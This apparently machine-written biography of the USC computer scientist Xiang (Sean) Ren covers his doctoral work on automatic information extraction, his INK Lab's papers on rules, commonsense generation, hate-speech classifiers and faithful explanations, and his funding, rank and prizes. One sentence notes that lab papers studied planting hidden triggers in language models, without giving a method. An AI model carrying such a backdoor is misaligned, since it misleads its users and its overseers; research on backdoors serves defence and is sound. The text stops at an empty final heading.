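# Xiang Ren: From Data Mining at Illinois to the INK Lab at USC

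## Education and doctoral research at Illinois

Xiang Ren, who also goes by Sean Ren, is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC). He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that gets computers to interpret and produce human language. He earned his doctorate in 2018 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Jiawei Han, and by that August he was an assistant professor at USC. On his website, Ren now describes himself as an associate professor, holder of USC's Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair and head of its Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab. He has also advised Snapchat and worked at the Allen Institute for AI. He is chief executive of Sahara AI, which he co-founded in 2023. The company uses a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers, to record who owns AI data and models.

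### Degrees and the stay at Stanford

Ren's first degree appears to have been a Bachelor of Engineering in computer science from Zhejiang University in China, but the evidence is weak. The Org's *Xiang Ren*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists the degree without a year and wrongly assigns his USC chair to the Allen Institute.

Ren was first interested in mathematics and physics, and became interested in computing in his junior year of college, he told Ballon (2024) in *Xiang Ren Honored as one of MIT Technology Review Innovators Under 35*, an interview for USC's engineering school. He liked that so much of computer science follows from rigorous mathematics and that a program does what its author expects, calling it "a very controllable subject". He encountered AI only at the end of his undergraduate years.

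Ren received a master's degree from Illinois in 2016 and a doctorate in 2018, according to *Xiang Ren’s Dissertation Recognized With SIGKDD Dissertation Award* (Mercer, 2018), a notice from the computer science department. The notice also gives Han's and Ren's accounts of the supervision, both of them warm, since it was marking a prize. Han called the doctoral work "brilliant". Ren said that Han included him in grant-proposal writing, paper reviewing and meetings of principal investigators, had him give guest lectures, and spent hours on weekend nights advising him remotely on his projects and on how to write papers. Ren credited all this with preparing him for an academic career.

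The dates of Ren's time at Stanford are unclear. On The Tech Optimist, a podcast from Alumni Ventures, which has invested in Sahara AI, he mentioned five years of doctoral study and "a year as a postdoc at Stanford" before USC. A postdoc normally follows the doctorate, but Illinois dates his dissertation, *Mining entity and relation structures from text* (2018), to 19 April 2018, with the degree following in May, and by 23 August the Illinois notice already placed him at USC. If he spent a whole year at Stanford, most of it must have overlapped with the doctorate. He was still an Illinois doctoral candidate in April 2017, when Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2017) outlined a conference tutorial in *Constructing Structured Information Networks from Massive Text Corpora*. *Xiang Ren*, his biography at USC's Information Sciences Institute, gives his Stanford role as "research scholar" rather than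 postdoc, which fits the dates better. His own website mentions time with two Stanford groups, NLP and SNAP, without titles or dates.

### A first paper on recommendation

Ren's doctoral work began with recommendation. He and his coauthors in Han's group were interested in networks that link several kinds of things, such as films, actors, directors and viewers. His first paper, *Personalized Entity Recommendation* (Yu, Ren and colleagues, 2014), used such networks to suggest films and local businesses, and later won a Test of Time award.

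In their example, Alice and Bob both watch *Pacific Rim*, Alice because she likes robots and monsters and Bob because his friends went. A system that applies one formula to both will serve at least one of them badly. The proposed system scores an unseen film along several kinds of path, such as from a film the user has watched, through an actor, to another film. It counts the connecting paths and divides by a measure of how well connected each film is, so that famous films don't score high just because they have many connections. If two films have two actors each and share one, the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. The system then groups users with similar habits, learns how much each kind of path matters for each group, and blends the groups' weights for an individual user.

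On a film dataset built from MovieLens and IMDb, the method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.553, compared with 0.494 for the best competing method. This measure is higher when the right items appear nearer the top of the list. On Yelp, where there was far less data per user, the score was 0.051, compared with 0.038. The relative gain was larger on Yelp, but most of the recommendations were still wrong.

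IMDb had already linked films to their actors, but most information about the world is in ordinary text, where nobody has made such links. Ren's dissertation is about making them automatically.

### The effort-light method

Ren's doctoral research was in information extraction, which means turning free text into structured facts, such as which people, places and organisations it names and how they are related. Researchers usually had people label thousands of sentences by hand, then trained a program on them. This is slow and expensive, and often has to be repeated for new kinds of text because a program trained on news tends to fail on medical papers or tweets. Ren's alternative, which he called "effort-light", takes its labels from a knowledge base, a structured store of facts about things in the world and the relations between them. He mostly used Freebase. *Mining Structures of Factual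 Knowledge from Text* (2018), a book, summarises the doctoral work.

*CoType* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure in its fullest form. A program first looks for candidate names by cutting sentences into segments. It scores each segment by how regularly its words occur together and by its grammatical pattern, using names from the knowledge base as good examples. Two proper nouns in a row, as in "San Francisco", score high, while "a few miles" scores low. Linking software then matches some of the candidates to entries in the knowledge base, usually fewer than half in specialised collections.

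The program labels each matched name with every type the knowledge base lists for that entity, and each pair of matched names in a sentence with every relation listed between them. This automatic labelling is called distant supervision. A model trained on these labels then assigns types and relations to the names that had no match.

Distant supervision copies labels from the knowledge base regardless of what the sentence is about. Ren, He and colleagues (2016) use Donald Trump as their example in *Label Noise Reduction in Entity Typing by Heterogeneous Partial-Label Embedding*. The knowledge base lists him as a person, artist, actor, politician and businessman, and distant supervision attaches all five labels to each sentence that mentions him. Only "person" and "politician" are right in one of their sentences, while "person", "artist" and "actor" are right in another, about a television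 show. The extra labels are label noise. Relation labels have the same problem. For example, a sentence about Barack Obama's birth in the United States also gets the label "president of".

The amount of label noise depends on how fine-grained the types are. Ren and colleagues found conflicting labels on 22 to 28 per cent of the names in three standard datasets, and on 52 per cent in a *New York Times* corpus with 446 types. They wrote that a majority of training examples are noisy, but their figures support this only for the *New York Times* corpus. Counting names with conflicting labels, such as actor and singer, only approximates the noise, because it misses names whose single label is wrong and includes the occasional person whom the sentence does present as both.

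Most earlier systems treated every copied label as true. A few deleted examples with suspicious labels, but applying all the deletion rules removed between 23 and 61 per cent of the data. Ren and his co-authors kept every example and required the model to fit only the best candidate label for each.

In CoType, the model represents each mention of a name, each type and each clue from the surrounding words as a vector, here a list of 50 numbers. The fit between a mention and a type is the dot product of their vectors. Let *a* be the mention's highest score among its candidate types, and *b* its highest score among all other types. The training penalty is

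max(0, 1 − (*a* − *b*)).

The penalty disappears once the best candidate scores at least 1 higher than every non-candidate. Suppose that a mention of Trump scores 2.0 with "politician", 0.3 with "actor" and 0.5 with "athlete", which is not one of his candidate types. Then *a* − *b* is 1.5, so there is no penalty to push the mention towards "actor". A conventional classifier that takes all five labels as true would penalise the low score for "actor" and pull the mention's vector towards that type.

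The method ranks "politician" above "actor" by using context from the whole collection. Words such as "presidential" and "campaign" occur beside many names, and training moves the vectors of names that share such words closer together. A mention of Trump next to "campaign" therefore ends up near mentions of other politicians. If the linking software matches a name to the wrong entry, however, all the candidate labels may be wrong, and the method cannot correct them. Both papers leave that problem to the makers of linking tools.

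### From ClusType to CoType

Ren developed the method over several systems. *ClusType* (Ren, El-Kishky and colleagues, 2015) mainly addressed names that match nothing in the knowledge base and names that could mean several things. "Washington", for example, may be a government, a city or a sports team. The phrase that connects it to another name often shows which is meant, since allies are governments and opponents in a match are teams. But many such phrases are rare, and one like "won the game 34-28 over" may never recur. ClusType groups it with "beat", which connects the same types of name, and shares type information across the whole group. Grouping phrases and assigning types each improve the other, so the program alternates between them.

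The search for candidate names was deliberately broad, because a later stage can discard false candidates but cannot recover missed ones. On Yelp reviews it found 85 per cent of the names, against 25 per cent for a standard tool, though only 31 per cent of its candidates were real names. Across news, Yelp reviews and tweets, Ren and colleagues reported F1 scores on average 37 per cent above those of the best competing method. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.

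Ren and colleagues report in their tutorial that ClusType was also used at Microsoft Bing and the US Army Research Laboratory. The claim comes from its builders, but ClusType's authors included researchers from both Microsoft and the laboratory, who would have been in a position to know.

ClusType gave each name one broad type. PLE (partial-label embedding), from the 2016 paper with the Trump example, dealt with fine-grained types arranged in a tree, where an actor is a kind of artist and an artist is a kind of person. It introduced the rule that only the best candidate must fit, and treated label cleaning as a separate task. It also used how closely types are related. "Actor" is closer to "director" than to "author" because more people in the knowledge base are both actors and directors than both actors and authors. PLE's accuracy in picking the right labels was on average 25 per cent higher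 than that of the next best method, and existing typing programs did better when trained on the cleaned data.

AFET (automatic fine-grained entity typing) followed later in 2016. While PLE had cleaned training data for other programs, AFET applied partial-label embedding, organised by the tree of types, to assign types to new names.

CoType added relations, which it learns together with types. Earlier programs typically found names, then typed them, then looked for relations, so a mistake in typing carried over into the relations. CoType places names in one vector space and relations in another, and links the two by requiring that the vector of the first name plus the vector of the relation be close to the vector of the second name. If the context marks "US" as a place rather than an organisation, "travelled to" becomes a more likely relation than "president of", and evidence about the relation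 can also correct the type.

Ren and colleagues tested CoType on *New York Times* articles (NYT), Wikipedia articles (Wiki-KBP) and biomedical abstracts (BioInfer). The methods they compared it with included ordinary classifiers trained on the copied labels as if they were correct, two network-embedding methods, a neural model, and MultiR, an earlier system designed for noisy labels. They also compared it with DS-Joint, which extracts names and relations together but was designed for sentences labelled by hand. The table gives F1 for the full task of finding names in raw text and stating how they are related.

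| Dataset | Training sentences | Best competitor | CoType, relations only | Full CoType |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT | 1.18 million | 0.354 (DS-Joint) | 0.419 | 0.463 |
| Wiki-KBP | 1.51 million | 0.335 (logistic classifier) | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| BioInfer | 521,000 | 0.353 (logistic classifier) | 0.440 | 0.474 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 25 per cent, is the mean of three relative gains of about 31, 10 and 34 per cent. On news and biomedical text, well over half of the gain came from the relations-only version, which has the tolerant penalty but does not link relations to the types of the names. On Wikipedia, where only 9 per cent of the relation labels conflicted, that version barely beat the logistic classifier, and nearly all of the improvement came from learning types and relations together. This pattern is what one would expect if the penalty works as intended.

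CoType's absolute scores were modest. At the setting that gave the best F1, more than half of the relations it extracted from news were wrong, as were about two-thirds of those from Wikipedia. The test sets were also small, at 395, 448 and 708 sentences. Still, CoType often found the correct relation when its rivals did not. Given a report that the film-maker Blake Edwards had died in a Santa Monica hospital, MultiR and the logistic classifier both returned "country of birth", while CoType returned "place of death" and identified Edwards as a director and Santa Monica as a city. It was also fast, taking about four minutes on the news data, compared with 22 hours for DS-Joint.

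Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language, have since changed the task. Researchers can now give a model a list of the types they want. *Knowledge-enhanced large language model construction for garlic cultivation using GraphRAG* uses a list of ten, including pests and diseases, planting time and variety.

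## The INK Lab at USC: research, people and funding

Ren founded the INK Lab at USC and still leads it. According to its website, the lab studies machine learning that needs few labels, and language processing and reasoning that draw on stored knowledge. The lab began in or around 2018. Its news list starts in April of that year, when Ren was finishing his dissertation at Illinois, but several early entries are about Ren himself, such as the publication of his book, so the list may start earlier than the lab did.

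Ren is a professor in the computer science department and also has an appointment at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), a research institute within the university. The lab belongs to ISI's Center on Knowledge Graphs. USC ISI describes Ren as a research team leader, while USC Viterbi's *USC at ICLR 2026* (2026) calls him a principal scientist at ISI.

The lab's interests changed over the four years covered by its news list, which ends in June 2022. In 2018 the lab announced ReMine, a program for information extraction, and workshops on learning from small amounts of labelled data. By February 2021 Ren was lecturing on teaching machines through human explanations, and many of the announcements concerned commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences that people make without stating them. EMNLP, a major NLP conference, accepted ten of the lab's papers in 2019 and twelve in each of the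 next two years, counting those in its companion volume, *Findings*.

### Rules instead of labelled sentences

Ren's doctoral systems copied labels from a knowledge base and then had to handle the resulting errors. *NERO* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2019) took its labels from rules instead. Each rule pairs a pattern with a relation. For example, a person's name followed by "founded" and an organisation's name indicates that the person founded the organisation. A program collects the word sequences that occur at least three times between two names. People then discard the uninformative ones and assign a relation to each of the rest.

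Such rules are accurate but match very few sentences, because a rule containing "founded" misses a sentence with "created" instead. On TACRED, a standard test collection with 42 relation types, 270 rules had a precision of 85 per cent and a recall of 11 per cent.

NERO therefore has a component that measures how close a sentence is to a rule. It turns both into vectors, giving more weight to the important words, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an exact match. Nobody has marked which sentences belong with which rules, so this component learns from the rules alone. Training moves rules for the same relation closer together and rules for different relations further apart. In one example, the component had learned that "chairman" is close to both "Chief" and "Executive". NERO then labels each unmatched sentence with the relation of its nearest rule and gives closer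 matches more weight when training the final classifier.

NERO scored an F1 of 51.3 per cent on TACRED, compared with 43.6 for the best competing method that used the same rules and text. Without the unmatched sentences, its score fell to 42.9, so the looser matching accounts for the gain. Its lead on a second collection, SemEval, was under two points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SemEval's sentences are so short and simple that looser matching adds little.

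On TACRED, a conventional classifier needed about 3,000 labelled sentences to match NERO's performance with 270 rules. People took about 20 seconds to label either a rule or a sentence, so labelling the rules would take roughly an hour and a half and labelling the sentences fifteen hours or more. These timings come from five computer science students, and people without their training might find rules harder to judge. Like CoType, NERO was developed before researchers could simply give a language model a list of what to look for.

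### A test of common sense

Information extraction recovers what a text states, but people leave most everyday knowledge unstated. In 2019, most tests of commonsense reasoning were multiple-choice. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) instead tests whether models can write a sentence that describes an ordinary scene using all the words in a given set of three to five common words.

One set is *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*. A good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". Writing it requires knowing that dogs catch frisbees but don't throw them, and so adding a person who isn't on the list. The models that Lin and colleagues tested sometimes wrote grammatical sentences in which the dog threw the frisbee.

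The word sets came from captions of photographs and videos, because words chosen at random, such as *apple*, *fold* and *rope*, may not fit any ordinary scene. The collection has 35,141 sets and about 79,000 sentences. For the test items, Lin and colleagues paid crowd workers to write new sentences, since models might already have been trained on the captions. They also made sure that no two words from a test set had occurred together in a training set. A model given *pear*, *basket*, *pick*, *put* and *tree* had no training examples with pears and had to generalize from similar things, such as apples.

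The main measure, SPICE, compares what a model's sentence describes with what people's sentences describe, including which things are present and how they are related. The best model, Google's T5, scored 28.9, while people scored 52.4. The human score is well below 100 because SPICE compares one person's sentence with other people's, and people can imagine different scenes from the same words.

T5 used 95 per cent of the words, so few of its failures came from leaving words out. Another model used nearly as many but scored only 20.1 on SPICE, because it tended to force them into nonsensical sentences. Five graduate students also compared sentences from six models for plausibility, and their ranking correlated closely with the SPICE ranking (0.94). This is good support for the measure, although six models are a small sample.

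Training on CommonGen helped a little with other tasks. Lin and colleagues had a model trained on it write a sentence for each possible answer in a multiple-choice test of common sense, then gave these sentences to a second model as context. The second model's accuracy rose from 76.9 to 78.4 per cent, but sentences from weaker CommonGen models lowered it.

These scores are now out of date, and current models routinely write sentences like the one about the frisbee. T5 was trained on more than 32,000 of the word sets before it was tested, whereas *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the test items to large language models without that training. It also used the items differently, to check whether a model includes the words it is told to include.

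### Why a classifier sees hate speech

Ren's group also used explanations to find and correct a model's mistakes. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to detect hate speech using posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of it. The classifier flagged a *New York Times* sentence about Africans' fear of "black against black" ethnic hatred. It had learned to treat the names of social groups, such as "black", "Muslim" and "gay", as evidence of hatred in themselves.

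One remedy is to delete these names from the text, but that removes information about whom a post is about, so the classifier misses more real hate speech.

Kennedy and colleagues instead measured how much each word contributes to the classifier's decision. Their method hides the word and records how far the "hate" score falls. Since a word's effect depends on its neighbours, the method also replaces the neighbours with others that a language model suggests, and averages the fall over many such versions. Call this average φ(*w*) for a word *w*. During training, they added a penalty for every group name in a post:

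α × the sum of φ(*w*)².

The list had 25 such names. The strength of the penalty is set by α. A classifier can avoid the penalty only if a group name by itself has little effect on the prediction. The name can still matter in some contexts, such as next to an insult, because φ averages over many contexts.

They tested the classifiers on 1,586 Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false alarm. In *Reproducibility Report* (2021), Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later repeated the experiment using the original code. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

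| Classifier trained on Gab | F1 on Gab, original | Accuracy on news, original | F1 on Gab, repeat | Accuracy on news, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1 | not run | not run |

In the original experiment, the strong penalty cut false alarms on news from about 22 per cent of articles to 10. Deleting the names reduced them nearly as much but lowered F1 on Gab by more than four points. The differences in F1 between ordinary BERT and the two penalised versions are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the penalty reduced false alarms without clearly making detection better or worse.

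The penalty also moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in a ranking of words by their contribution to the "hate" score, and moved "poisoned" and "blamed" up by several hundred. But the improved classifier still could not reason across sentences. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a post that reports Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was telling the truth.

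Purohit and colleagues concluded that only two of the study's four main claims held up, but their verdicts don't fit their own numbers well. They rejected the claim that the penalty outperforms deleting names on Gab mainly by finding more of the hate speech, yet in their run it found 66 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when they deleted the names. They accepted the claimed improvement on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, although there the penalty lowered their accuracy on news from 91.9 to 90.9 per cent. They also rejected a claim about training time, which they measured on slower hardware. Their Gab scores are lower throughout, but three classifiers in the table they repeated rank in the same order as in the original. A fourth, with a simpler penalty that leaves the neighbouring words alone, went from just above name deletion on F1 to just below it. The evidence for the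 method is therefore fairly good on Gab and weak on Stormfront.

### Reasons that match the answer

Later language models could explain their answers in sentences, but a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with the answer. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked at 100 explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that 42 added nothing to what was already in the question, and 37 did not justify the answer.

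This matters when developers use a large "teacher" model to write explanations for training a small "student" model. The student may learn to write empty explanations too. It may also learn to guess the answer directly from the question, so that its explanation has no influence on the answer.

SCOTT changes how both models work. Asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, an ordinary teacher model wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. To get better reasons, Wang and colleagues had the teacher compare how likely each next word is given the right answer with how likely it is given a wrong one. The teacher picks the word with the highest value of

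log P(word, given the right answer) + log [P(word, given the right answer) / P(word, given the wrong answer)].

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.30 whichever answer the teacher is given. Its second term is zero, so its total is −1.20. Another word has a probability of 0.20 with the right answer but only 0.05 with the wrong one. Its total is −1.61 + 1.39, or −0.22, so the teacher selects it even though it is less likely than the first word given the right answer. With this method, the teacher generated an explanation that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries.

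To make the student use its explanations, the teacher also writes explanations for wrong answers. The student trains on both kinds, with a keyword to tell them apart, and has to give the wrong answer when the explanation supports it. Since the same question has different answers depending on the explanation, the student can't rely on the question alone.

The experiments used GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, as the teacher and versions of T5, with 3 billion, as the students. When people judged 100 of the teacher's explanations, the share that supported the answer rose from 48 to 63 per cent with the new method, although the judges often disagreed. One explanation that they rated as an improvement argued that a dozen pickles would be bad for high blood pressure because they contain 0.5 grams of sodium, against a recommended daily intake of 2.4 grams, but those figures suggest the opposite.

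The evidence about the students is stronger. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half of the words in the students' explanations and had the students answer again. A student trained on explanations written by people lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on one dataset, so its answers had mostly not depended on its explanations. SCOTT's students lost more accuracy, and gained more when given better explanations. They were about as accurate as the other students on the original questions. Larger students were more accurate, but their answers depended less on their explanations, which suggests that scale alone would not solve the problem.

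Researchers are still working on this with models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) analyses such reasoning sentence by sentence and concludes that the models decide on an answer early and explain it afterwards.

### Members and funding

Students led much of this work. Wenxuan Zhou was first author of NERO, and Bill Yuchen Lin, who co-wrote it, was first author of CommonGen. Xisen Jin shared first authorship of the hate-speech study with Brendan Kennedy. Peifeng Wang led SCOTT during an internship at Amazon, where four of the paper's six authors worked. The lab has also had undergraduate members, including Ryan Moreno and Lily Cao, who won a USC award for outstanding students in 2020.

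Underline, a website that hosts conference talks, lists 57 presentations for Ren, although some appear twice. Jun Yan was the first author of two of the more recent papers, both on planting hidden triggers in language models. Qinyuan Ye led another on how well researchers can predict what such models will be able to do, and Brihi Joshi led a study of whether people find models' explanations useful.

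Much of the money came from the US government. In April 2021 the lab announced a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career academics, to support its work on teaching machines through human explanations. The sources for the award are the lab, ISI and Ren himself. An earlier NSF grant, announced in September 2018, funded collaborative research on how scientific concepts arise and spread.

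On his website, Ren also lists six programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and two of IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. The papers confirm some of this. Lin and colleagues acknowledge support for CommonGen from DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme and an IARPA contract, and Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge the same contract. Another DARPA grant, from June 2019, was for AI that imitates how children learn language.

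Companies seem to have paid for smaller, more specific projects, judging by their subjects, though the lab's announcements do not give amounts. JP Morgan funded research on interpretable reasoning, Google on explainable recommendation and Sony on learning from explanations in ordinary language. Adobe supported work on recommendation, and Facebook gave an award in December 2021 for reducing bias in language models. Amazon and Snapchat were research partners as well as donors. Amazon employees co-wrote SCOTT, and Snapchat employees co-wrote NERO.

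### Work since 2022

The lab has remained active since its news list ended. USC NLP, the website of the university's language researchers, still lists the lab. In April 2026, USC Viterbi named Ren a co-author of a paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

*ELI-Why* (2025) extends the lab's interest in explanations from whether they fit a model's answer, which SCOTT had tested, to whether they suit the reader. The researchers asked models to write explanations for readers with different levels of education, then had people judge how well these suited their intended readers. Joshi and her co-authors thank members of the INK Lab and acknowledge funding from HIATUS, one of the IARPA programmes on Ren's list.

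Explanations from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, often missed the intended level and were particularly uninformative for advanced learners. In automatic measurements of several model families, explanations requested for different school grades were often about equally complex, which is a likely reason for the problem.

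## Academic rank, endowed chair and prizes

Ren joined USC as an assistant professor in late 2017 or the first half of 2018 and became an associate professor between 2021 and early 2024. According to *Sean Ren* on IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia about the blockchain business, he joined in December 2017 and received both the promotion and the Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair in September 2022. No CV or USC notice seems to be available to confirm the arrival or the promotion, but other evidence makes both dates plausible.

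### From assistant to associate professor

USC Viterbi wrote in *Want to Know the Secret of a Good Idea?* (2019) that Ren "joined USC in 2017 after earning his Ph.D." This supports the year of arrival, but the order must be wrong, since Illinois dates the doctorate to spring 2018. Universities often hire people who are still finishing a dissertation, so Ren may have had the USC post in December and completed his degree the following spring. USC may also have hired him in 2017 to start work later.

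The best evidence for when Ren was promoted is his partly updated USC ISI page. The heading lists him as an associate professor, but the biography below it still says "assistant professor". The biography also mentions his CAREER grant, which his lab announced in April 2021, so he was still an assistant professor that spring unless someone added the grant to an older text without changing his rank. MIT Technology Review called him an associate professor in its entry for a 2023 award, and Ballon did so in February 2024.

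IQ.wiki's date for the promotion, September 2022, fits between these dates but may be a guess. *Xiang Ren (Sean Ren)*, an unofficial copy of Ren's website, includes several years of dated news. In that month's news, Ren announced the chair but didn't mention a promotion. The wiki's list of his prizes follows the site's almost item by item, so its author may have seen the news about the chair and assumed that the new rank came with it.

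Ren very probably has tenure, since promotion to associate professor at an American university usually brings it, although USC's notices about him include his rank but not his tenure status. Tenure is a permanent post from which the university can dismiss the holder only for serious reasons, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. It is meant to let academics pursue slow or unpopular research without fearing for their jobs. Assistant professors normally have fixed-term contracts, and the university must decide whether to keep them by a deadline, often after about six years. If IQ.wiki's dates are right, Ren was promoted in under five years, a little faster than usual.

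Tenure reviews consider teaching and service as well as research. According to IQ.wiki, Ren has taught courses on deep learning and on extracting knowledge from text, and has been information director of SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), since September 2018. Ren also lists many conferences where he was an area chair, overseeing the review of papers on one subject. In 2022 he was a senior area chair for commonsense reasoning at EMNLP. These roles are decent evidence of standing, because conference organisers give them to people whose judgement they trust.

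Ren still appears to be an associate professor of computer science in late 2026. His website and USC Dornsife's *Sean (Xiang) Ren, Ph.D* both give that title, though neither page is dated. The unofficial copy of his website, which has news up to December 2025, also gives it.

His department, however, is now part of a new school, the USC Mark and Mary Stevens School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence. USC launched the school in 2024 and celebrated its naming in October 2026, after a $200 million gift. According to Cohen (2026), in *Moving at the Speed of Light*, the school is meant to connect computing with USC's 22 other schools. The site menu on USC Viterbi's *The AI Hiring Spree* lists the Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science under the Stevens School. The Stevens School remains closely tied to USC Viterbi, and its director, Gaurav Sukhatme, is also Viterbi's interim dean. The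 change seems to add a layer above Ren's department without affecting his rank or his post at ISI.

### The Viterbi chair

An endowed chair is an academic title that comes with funding, and holding one does not mean chairing a department. A donor gives the university money to invest, and the income supports whoever holds the chair. When USC Viterbi announced four such appointments in 2017, it called an endowed chair one of the highest honours a university can give and said the funding can help pay for research.

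Early-career chairs are for promising younger academics, and they also help the USC Viterbi School of Engineering compete for faculty. In the school's *Viterbi School Establishes New Early Career Chair in Electrical Engineering* (2009), Yannis Yortsos, the dean at the time, said he expected the new chair to help recruit and retain the best people in the field.

Ren's chair is named after Andrew Viterbi, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, and his wife Erna. The university announced that the couple were giving its engineering school $10 million for five endowed chairs and five graduate fellowships (USC, 2014). It did not say which chairs would be for early-career faculty, and the school already had a "Viterbi Early Career Chair" in 2009, so the funding for Ren's chair may predate this gift.

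Ren is one of five people with an Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair on USC Viterbi's list of named chairs, last updated in March 2024. The holders of such chairs change over time. Nora Ayanian, who works on teams of robots, received one in 2017 but was no longer on the list in 2024. Stacey Finley, a biomedical engineer who received a different early-career chair on the same occasion, had moved to another named professorship by then.

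USC's university-wide list, *Named Chairs and Professorships*, does not include Ren. It seems to be more recent than the engineering school's list, since it shows Sukhatme with a different chair, so Ren's term could have ended. But it also omits other people on the school's list, such as Haipeng Luo and Stefanos Nikolaidis, so it may be incomplete. Ren's own website still lists him as holding the chair.

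### Prizes for the doctoral work

Eleven of the 21 awards Ren lists are funding. Ten are research grants, mostly from companies, and the other is a doctoral fellowship from Google. The names obscure this slightly. The "Okawa Research Award" in his list appears in his news as an Okawa Research Grant, which seven people received in 2023. Grants are competitive too, but a sponsor chooses work it wants done, whereas a prize judges finished work.

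The other ten entries are awards for finished work or for Ren himself. They include a 2021 workshop prize and the David J. Kuck Outstanding Thesis Award. Ren dates the Kuck award to 2017, the year before his dissertation, so it may have been for his master's thesis. The table lists the remaining eight, each with a source other than Ren or his lab.

| Prize | Year | Given for | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
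| SIGKDD Doctoral Dissertation Award | 2018 | Dissertation | Mercer |
| WSDM Test of Time Award | 2024 | Recommendation paper of 2014 | Ballon |
| The Web Conference, best paper runner-up | 2020 | NERO | MIT Technology Review |
| NAACL Outstanding Paper Award | 2022 | NewsEdits | MIT Technology Review |
| ACL Outstanding Paper Award | 2023 | SCOTT | MIT Technology Review |
| Forbes Asia 30 Under 30 | 2019 | The person | USC Viterbi |
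| MIT Technology Review Innovators Under 35, Asia Pacific | 2023 | The person | MIT Technology Review |
| Samsung AI Researcher of the Year | 2023 | The person | IQ.wiki |

The ACM gives the SIGKDD award for outstanding work in data science, machine learning and data mining. By giving it to Ren, specialists ranked his method of labelling text automatically among the year's best doctoral work in his field. The award also reflects well on his supervisor, Jiawei Han. Mercer notes that three of Han's earlier students had received SIGKDD dissertation awards, in 2009, 2013 and 2015. Ren was therefore unusually well placed to learn what a prize-winning dissertation in data mining looks like.

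The test-of-time award from WSDM, an ACM conference on web search and data mining, is a different kind of evidence because it recognises an older paper that has proved influential. The committee could see what other researchers had made of the work over ten years. The paper compared its method with existing recommendation systems, so Ballon is too generous in crediting it with having "opened up the possibility" of personalised recommendation for shopping and social media. Ren was the second author, after Xiao Yu.

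### Prizes for single papers

NERO, the lab's system for learning from rules, was runner-up for best paper at The Web Conference in 2020. The other two prizes came from conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP. NewsEdits, a collection of successive versions of news articles that researchers can use to study how reporting changes as a story develops, won a prize from the ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, in 2022. According to the INK Lab, the award was for the paper's contribution as a resource, meaning data that others can use. SCOTT, a paper on explanations that match a model's answers, won a prize at the ACL's main conference in 2023.

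An outstanding-paper award ranks below a best-paper award, and a large conference gives out several, but it still distinguishes a paper from the hundreds of others accepted there. Committees choose these papers before or soon after publication, when few outsiders could have repeated the experiments. The lab's study of hate-speech classifiers, which other researchers did repeat, is not among Ren's prizewinning papers.

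Like NERO and SCOTT, NewsEdits had a student, Alexander Spangher, as its first author. In computer science, the first author typically does most of the work, while the head of the lab finds the money, helps choose the problem and supervises. Three prizes in four years, with three different first authors, are therefore better evidence of Ren's ability to run a lab than of his contribution to any one paper.

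### Honours for the person

Forbes named Ren to its Asia 30 Under 30 list in April 2019. USC Viterbi reported that the list had 300 entrepreneurs and other young leaders that year. Ren gives his category as healthcare and science, so Forbes was not comparing him mainly with other computer scientists.

MIT Technology Review chose Ren for the Asia-Pacific edition of its Innovators Under 35. The magazine gives the year as 2023, and Ren announced the honour that November. The date 2024 comes from USC, which published an interview with him about the award on 7 February 2024.

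The magazine's entry praises Ren for tests and datasets that show where language systems fail in unfamiliar situations, and for methods of giving such systems commonsense knowledge. He told Ballon that the award recognised his work at USC, and called it one of the most prestigious in the field. The list is regional and has an age limit, so the magazine compared him with only some of his peers. Both this list and the Forbes one cover Asia, although Ren works in Los Angeles. The magazine's entry says he "hails from" Asia Pacific, which suggests that origin was enough to qualify.

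These honours partly reflect the earlier ones. The magazine's entry cites four of his previous prizes, from the dissertation award to the one for SCOTT. The engineering school also considers earlier awards when it fills its chairs. Timothy Pinkston, its vice dean for faculty affairs, told USC Viterbi in 2017 that the school wanted to recognise young academics, "especially those who have already received prestigious external awards". Winning a few prizes makes it easier for a researcher to win others, so a long list reflects fewer separate judgements than it appears to.

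The Samsung award has the weakest evidence of the eight. Ren announced it in November 2023, the same month as the MIT Technology Review honour, without saying what work it was for. IQ.wiki also lists it, but probably got the information from him.

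## Work for Snapchat, the Allen Institute for AI and Sahara AI

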